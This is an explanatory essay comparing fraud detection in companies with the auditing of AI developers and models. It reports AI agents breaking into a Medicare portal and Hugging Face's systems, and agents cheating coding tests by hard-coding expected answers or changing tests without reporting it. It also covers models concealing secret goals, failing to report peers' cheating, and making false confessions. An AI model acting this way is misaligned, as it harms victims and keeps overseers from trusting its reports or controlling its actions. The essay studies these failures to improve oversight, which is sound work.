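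The episode resembles what happened to Andersen's former clients after Enron. In both cases, a scandal elsewhere gave people a reason to distrust records that had seemed fine, and they soon found misconduct that routine checks had missed. Dyck and colleagues used the closer scrutiny of Andersen's former clients to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Nobody can make a similar estimate from Anthropic's review, because there is no large comparison group of AI developers that received less scrutiny. Anthropic has also not published how many incidents of this kind it had caught by routine means, so it is unclear what share of the known incidents the three missed ones represent.

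The cases also differ in who conducted the review. New auditors went through the books of Andersen's former clients, whereas Anthropic examined its own records together with Irregular, whose environment had been part of the problem. Anthropic has since discussed an independent review with METR, which would include access to all the transcripts. OpenAI says Irregular has investigated a similar incident involving an OpenAI model and told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers.

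OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of runs going back to November 2025. By October 2026 it had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. It was using about 7,000 specialised chips for the search, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reported. After Hugging Face, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

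These searches support the optimists' claim that complete transcripts make AI easier to audit than a company. But the optimists tend to overlook that such searches are good at finding more of the behaviour that prompted them and can miss other kinds. OpenAI tuned its monitoring tools to recognise the types of behaviour it had seen in the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet. Neither search would have found a model that writes persuasive but wrong lease summaries.

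Outsiders can also depend on the developer to set the scope of an investigation. When METR examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the team's observation in late May, although OpenAI disclosed that observation itself. METR (2026) took no payment for this work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

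### Whether the warnings came in time

Every delay that can be calculated from the tables is under four months, compared with a median of 12 months in ACFE's fraud cases. This comparison is too favourable to AI developers. Agents capable of such break-ins have not existed for long, and OpenAI's search went back less than a year, so it could not have found an incident that had stayed hidden for as long as the typical fraud. If some of today's misbehaviour takes two years to surface, it will not enter the record until 2028.

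AI models also have much shorter lives than companies. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the sycophancy episode, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, the eight weeks that the Medicare breach went unrecorded would cover most of a version's time in use. Anthropic found out in late July, the month it released Opus 5, what Claude Opus 4.7 had done in April. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack began training in May or June, and OpenAI locked it away after discovering the breach in July, so an auditor who came once a year might never have seen it.

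A warning about an old model can still be useful, because the next model may have the same fault. If one model learned to cheat from a reward signal, a developer that reuses the signal will probably get another model that cheats. After the July breach, OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs and changed how it monitors them. The discovery came too late to protect Hugging Face, but early enough to affect the next models.

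Whether a delay of weeks is acceptable also depends on how quickly the harm builds up. Misleading answers usually do their damage gradually. If a model gives 1,000 tenants a day the wrong notice period, finding the fault after a month instead of a year spares over 300,000 people from being misled. Break-ins can move much faster. The agent entered and left the Medicare portal in about an hour, and the attack on Hugging Face spread across several of its systems within two days. The damage seems to have been limited in both cases, but reviewing old transcripts could not have prevented worse damage. Even the 48 hours in New South Wales was the time it took to tell the victim about a hack that had already happened.

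Earlier detection would not have been enough at OpenAI. One of its teams had seen the agents' forbidden behaviour about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the alert on 27 June came two weeks before they did. OpenAI concedes in its technical report, quoted by Axios, that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The people who noticed them did not stop the tests, and the people who handled the outage in July did not know what their colleagues had seen.

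## Whether anything in AI can replace the insider's tip

The OpenAI staff who saw the agents' forbidden messages were much like a bookkeeper who notices false invoices long before an auditor does. Tips, often from people with that kind of knowledge, exposed far more of the frauds in ACFE's survey than external audits did. If AI has no equivalent to these tips, developers and the public will have to rely on audits more than investors do.

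### Why large frauds produce tips

A large fraud takes several people. At HealthSouth, staff had to invent the profits, record them in the books of individual clinics and answer the auditors' questions. Dyck and colleagues argue that few frauds, if any, can happen without the knowledge of several employees, and that most of these employees are not accomplices who benefit. Employees learn about the fraud in the course of their normal work, whereas a short seller has to search through public accounts.

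A secret is hard to keep when many people know it, even if each person is unlikely to talk. Suppose everyone who knows about a fraud has a 5% chance of reporting it in any given year. If three people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 14%. If twenty know, it is 64%. This assumes that they decide independently. If all twenty follow the same manager, so that either all of them report or none do, the chance is only 5%.

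A good informant must know about the wrongdoing, be able to speak without losing too much, and convince somebody who can act. Pav Gill knew about Wirecard's fake transactions, but he left the company under pressure, and the German regulator's first response to his story was to protect Wirecard's share price.

### What a reward changes

Most employees who know about a fraud have good reasons to keep quiet. Dyck and colleagues found that the whistleblower concealed his or her identity in at least 37% of the cases that employees exposed. Many of those who gave their names had to change industries and often move to another town. One former trainee at the energy company Dynegy sought a reward for his information from a short seller, a newspaper, the government and a shareholders' lawyer, and ended up with a small consulting contract.

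Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. In the three settled cases among the large frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Such rewards are much more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers allowed for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. The prospect of money did not seem to attract baseless accusations, since weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere. The published percentages imply only about 17 healthcare frauds, seven of them exposed by employees, so the true effect could be much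 smaller or larger.

Legal protection without a reward seems to have achieved less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave corporate whistleblowers new protections in 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that these had any effect. Their data end in 2004, so they could have missed a slow improvement.

### Staff at AI companies

Employees of an AI company may know about an ignored warning, a skipped test or a safety claim that goes beyond the evidence. Auditors of AI developers look for the same things, and a tip could show them where to start. Some employees already talk to outsiders. OpenAI employees, for example, spoke to Reuters about the German wiki.

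Staff are much less likely to know when a model is fooling its evaluators. The people who made HealthSouth's false entries knew the entries were false, so there was always someone who could report the fraud. If training teaches a model to write convincing but wrong lease summaries, the engineers who ran the training may believe the summaries are good and so have nothing to report, whatever the reward. Staff may at most have a vague suspicion, as OpenAI's testers did about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

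Speaking out can be expensive for those who do know something. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

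Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because these laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the employees feared were not illegal. A bookkeeper who finds a forged invoice has no such difficulty. Sayidali and colleagues are campaigning for a new law, but this gap is real, and legislators have begun to address it:

- **California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger. It mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.
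- **European Union.** The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI providers, as Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, describes. They can send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Legal protection for people who use the channel was due to start only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.
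- **United States.** The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from May 2025, was still pending in early November 2026, after its sponsor had tried to speed it through in September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former staff and contractors. A draft House bill would also protect whistleblowers, but it would override state laws on model development for three years, Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports.

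The Senate bill would close part of the legal gap, because it covers a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger as well as breaches of federal law. But it offers no rewards, and the record on fraud suggests that protection alone may not persuade many people to come forward. Legal 500 points out that an employee of an AI company might still claim a reward under the False Claims Act if the company had defrauded the government. The employee might qualify if the company had used invented safety tests to sell a model to a government agency, but not if it had misled only the public.

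AI staff may be believed more easily than most whistleblowers because they can often attach a transcript of what a model did. Outsiders would still struggle to judge whether the transcript was typical, but an auditor with access to the full records could check. Combining a tip with an audit of the developer is therefore more useful than relying on either alone.

### Users and other outsiders

About a third of the tips in ACFE's survey came from customers and suppliers. AI systems have far more users than any company has suppliers, and users who complain about a chatbot are unlikely to lose their jobs over it.

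Suppliers are good informants partly because they keep their own records. A supplier knows which invoices he sent, so if a company's books contain other invoices in his name, he can prove they are false. Most people who ask a model to summarise a lease have not read it closely, so they have nothing to compare the summary with. Even a tenant who later learns the real notice period may have forgotten where she got the wrong one or assume she misread the summary.

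Users are best at reporting faults they can see, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Outsiders who already know the answer are the most likely to expose a convincing error, as when a client brings a property lawyer a bad AI summary. Victims of AI agents can also have independent records, and Hugging Face discovered its intruder through its own.

A single complaint is weak evidence, since every model makes some mistakes and some users are wrong. A developer can look for a pattern among thousands of complaints, but outsiders usually see only their own. In the EU, any person or organisation can also report a suspected breach of the AI Act, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires them to give their names and a detailed description. This could help the victim of a break-in, but a tenant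 with one wrong summary would probably struggle to show that anyone had broken the law.

### Whether models report each other

Developers increasingly run AI agents in groups, and an agent that sees another one cheat could tell the user. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how often this happens. They put three copies of a model in a team with a fourth agent whose messages they had scripted. Each of the three had a programming task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so no program that followed the instructions could pass them all. One task, for example, was to identify leap years by the usual rule, but a test wrongly expected 1900 to be a leap year.

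The researchers ran 420 teams of agents from seven models. In a third of the teams, the fourth agent said in the team chat that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did so. In another third, it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it posted nothing.

| Model | Cheated, silent peer | Cheated, honest peer | Cheated, cheating peer | Read the peer's message | Told the user that the peer had cheated |
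|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 90–97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% | 98% | 0–20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0–20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0–20% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% | 88% | 0–20% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 0–20% |

Overall, about 30% of the agents with a cheating peer reported it to the user, but nearly all of these were Claude models. The models that reported cheating were the ones that did not cheat themselves, but both come from Anthropic, so this pattern may reflect one company's training more than a general rule. GPT-5.6 Sol did not report the cheating, but it never read the message, so the experiment did not test whether it would have.

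DeepSeek agents also cheated more often after the peer's admission and much less often after the honest message. Among all agents that cheated, 14% described it as normal practice when the peer had cheated, compared with 3% when the peer had been silent. One DeepSeek agent gave the user a tip of sorts when it excused its cheating by saying it had followed "the team's established practice" and named the fourth agent as its source.

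Half of the teams were told that a human auditor would read their chat. Agents on those teams reported a cheating peer 31% of the time, compared with 29% on the other teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment made reporting easy because the peer announced what it had done. An agent checking another agent's lease summary would first have to notice that the summary was wrong, and a copy of the same model is likely to accept the same mistake. Twenty copies are also a poor substitute for twenty employees who decide independently whether to report, because if the model tends to stay silent, its copies will tend to as well.

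*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a system similar to the False Claims Act for AI agents. An agent that reported suspicious behaviour by another agent would receive a bounty if a human or automated overseer verified the report. Some of these informants could be separate agents that only monitor others. A monitor from another developer might have different blind spots, but the bounty would work only if the overseer could tell good reports from bad ones.

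### Asking the model itself

Optimists about AI audits have a good argument that the model itself can serve as the insider. It was present for everything it did, and an auditor can question it as often as she likes. A finance chief who confesses to fraud may go to prison, but a developer can decide in advance not to penalise a model for confessing, and can even reward it.

Sometimes a model does have misconduct of its own to report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) used AI judges to read the reasoning of agents that had cheated on coding tasks. In nearly every case, the reasoning showed that the agent was aware of what it was doing, but what the agents told the user varied widely by model. One Qwen agent changed a test it thought was wrong, reasoned that a human auditor would understand, and submitted no report. Mentioning an auditor made cheating Qwen and DeepSeek agents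 consider detection about three times as often in their reasoning, but neither model cheated less.

To encourage models to admit misbehaviour, OpenAI trained them to write a separate confession after their main answer and rewarded the confession only for its honesty, according to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026). A model that passed a programming test by copying the expected answer would keep any reward it earned for passing, and earn more by admitting what it did. The confessions reportedly missed few cases of misbehaviour.

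In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether honesty about small matters carries over to larger ones. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the model had to state truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave the model a task with a goal it was told to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more.

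When Li and colleagues asked the untrained model whether it had a hidden goal, it always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. With further questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the trained model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before, so the confession helped only if somebody asked for it and acted on the answer.

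One drawback of this method is that it trains the model to make mistakes so that it has some to report. *Split Personality Training* describes an alternative in which a small add-on to the model does the honest reporting, and the developer switches it off during ordinary work. The developer can then make the add-on as quick to flag problems as they like without making the model itself less useful.

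The secret goals were also unusually easy to report because, unlike faults learned from ratings, they were written in the model's instructions. Li and colleagues found that the model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

### False confessions

Some models confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned three models about four faults, including inventing citations, that none of them had been trained to have. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of answers, while the two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%.

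False confessions can be quite detailed. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model without any planted fault claimed to have specific, sinister goals, mostly keeping users engaged and collecting data. The details depended largely on the question. An auditor who heard only this confession might think she had found a serious problem.

False confessions limit what an auditor gains by asking a model the same question many times. If a faulty model confesses in only 5% of attempts, 100 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one confession. But a model without the fault that falsely confesses in 2.5% of attempts has a 92% chance of producing one too. The auditor therefore has to compare the model's confession rate with that of a similar model she knows doesn't have the fault.

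Unreliable confessions can still be useful in training. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compared two penalties for cheating by a coding model, one based on a separate detector and the other on the model's own report. The self-report was much less accurate about honest work, giving it an average suspicion score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 from the detector. Yet both penalties cut cheating to about 1% of attempts late in training. Penalising self-reported cheating is riskier than OpenAI's arrangement, however, because it also gives the model an incentive to deny cheating.

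### Errors the model does not report

A model may fail to report a mistake because it has not detected it, or it may detect the mistake and still not report it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied unreported mistakes in a small model that solved arithmetic puzzles by combining four given numbers to reach a target. The researchers first trained the model to report when it had failed, then trained it further with a reward that depended only on solving the puzzle.

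They repeated this second stage 20 times with different random choices. The final models were similarly good at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49%, but the share of their failures that they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, close to the 68% before the second stage, so the training made the admission rate unpredictable more than it lowered it. In one set of runs that continued from the same half-trained model, the final rate ranged from 11% to 88%.

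A developer could therefore test one version of a model, find that it usually admits its mistakes, and release a retrained version that usually does not. Ordinary accuracy scores would not reveal the change. These findings come from small models solving simple puzzles, but the researchers also saw wide variation in larger models, whose puzzle performance varied more too.

It is unclear how many of the models that did not admit their mistakes had detected them. Telling a model that a checker had found its answer wrong did not make its admissions more consistent. Starting the admission for it had a larger effect. Silence may therefore be partly habit, but Feng and colleagues could not separate habit from ignorance. Ignorance is the harder problem for an auditor, because even an honest model cannot report an error in its lease summary that it has not detected.

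Asking a model what it would do is even less useful than asking what it has done. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would lie under pressure, misuse a tool or give in to objections. The predictions were almost uncorrelated with the models' behaviour (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). A model's own answers predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did.

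### A reward for honesty needs a judge who can tell

OpenAI's approach removes the cost of confessing, but somebody still has to decide which confessions are honest. Suppose a model has misled a user, and a judge rewards any report that seems truthful. Let *c* be the chance that the judge believes a true confession, and *q* the chance that the judge sees through a false denial. A confession then earns the reward with probability *c*, and a denial with probability 1 − *q*. Training favours confession only if

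*c* > 1 − *q*

On a programming task, a judge who can see the copied answer in the code might believe 95% of true confessions and catch 90% of false denials. If the model is rewarded when the judge believes it, confessing earns the reward 95% of the time and denying only 10%, so the model should learn to confess. On a task about a lease, a judge who cannot find the relevant clause might believe 70% of true confessions but catch only 10% of false denials. Denying then earns the reward 90% of the time and confessing 70%, so the same training teaches the model to deny.

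A judge cannot solve this by believing every confession. Under that rule, a model that had done nothing wrong would be safest making up a confession, because the judge might not believe its truthful denial.

Current AI judges make mistakes of this kind. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave three models a verified record and asked them to judge whether someone reporting on it was lying. Even in the simplest case, where the report matched the record, they cleared the honest reporter only 62% to 84% of the time. When the answer was stated in the text, they got at least 96% of these cases right, so they had understood the question.

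Developers can avoid part of the problem by rewarding honesty only where they know the truth and hoping the habit carries over to other cases. Li and colleagues' results are encouraging, since a few hundred school questions were enough to make a model reveal secret goals. Feng and colleagues also found that a model kept a habit much more reliably when training tied the habit to a clear rule. But nobody can easily check whether honesty has carried over to the cases that matter most, because in those cases the developer doesn't know the truth.

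Even a partly honest model could help an auditor the way a tip does, by showing her where to look. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lease summaries are misleading, and the model expresses doubt about 30% of those and 2% of the sound ones. It flags 34 summaries, of which 15 are misleading. A lawyer who checks only those will find a problem in 44% of them, compared with 5% if she picks summaries at random. But she will miss the other 35 misleading summaries, which the model presents with full confidence, so she should also check some that it did not flag.
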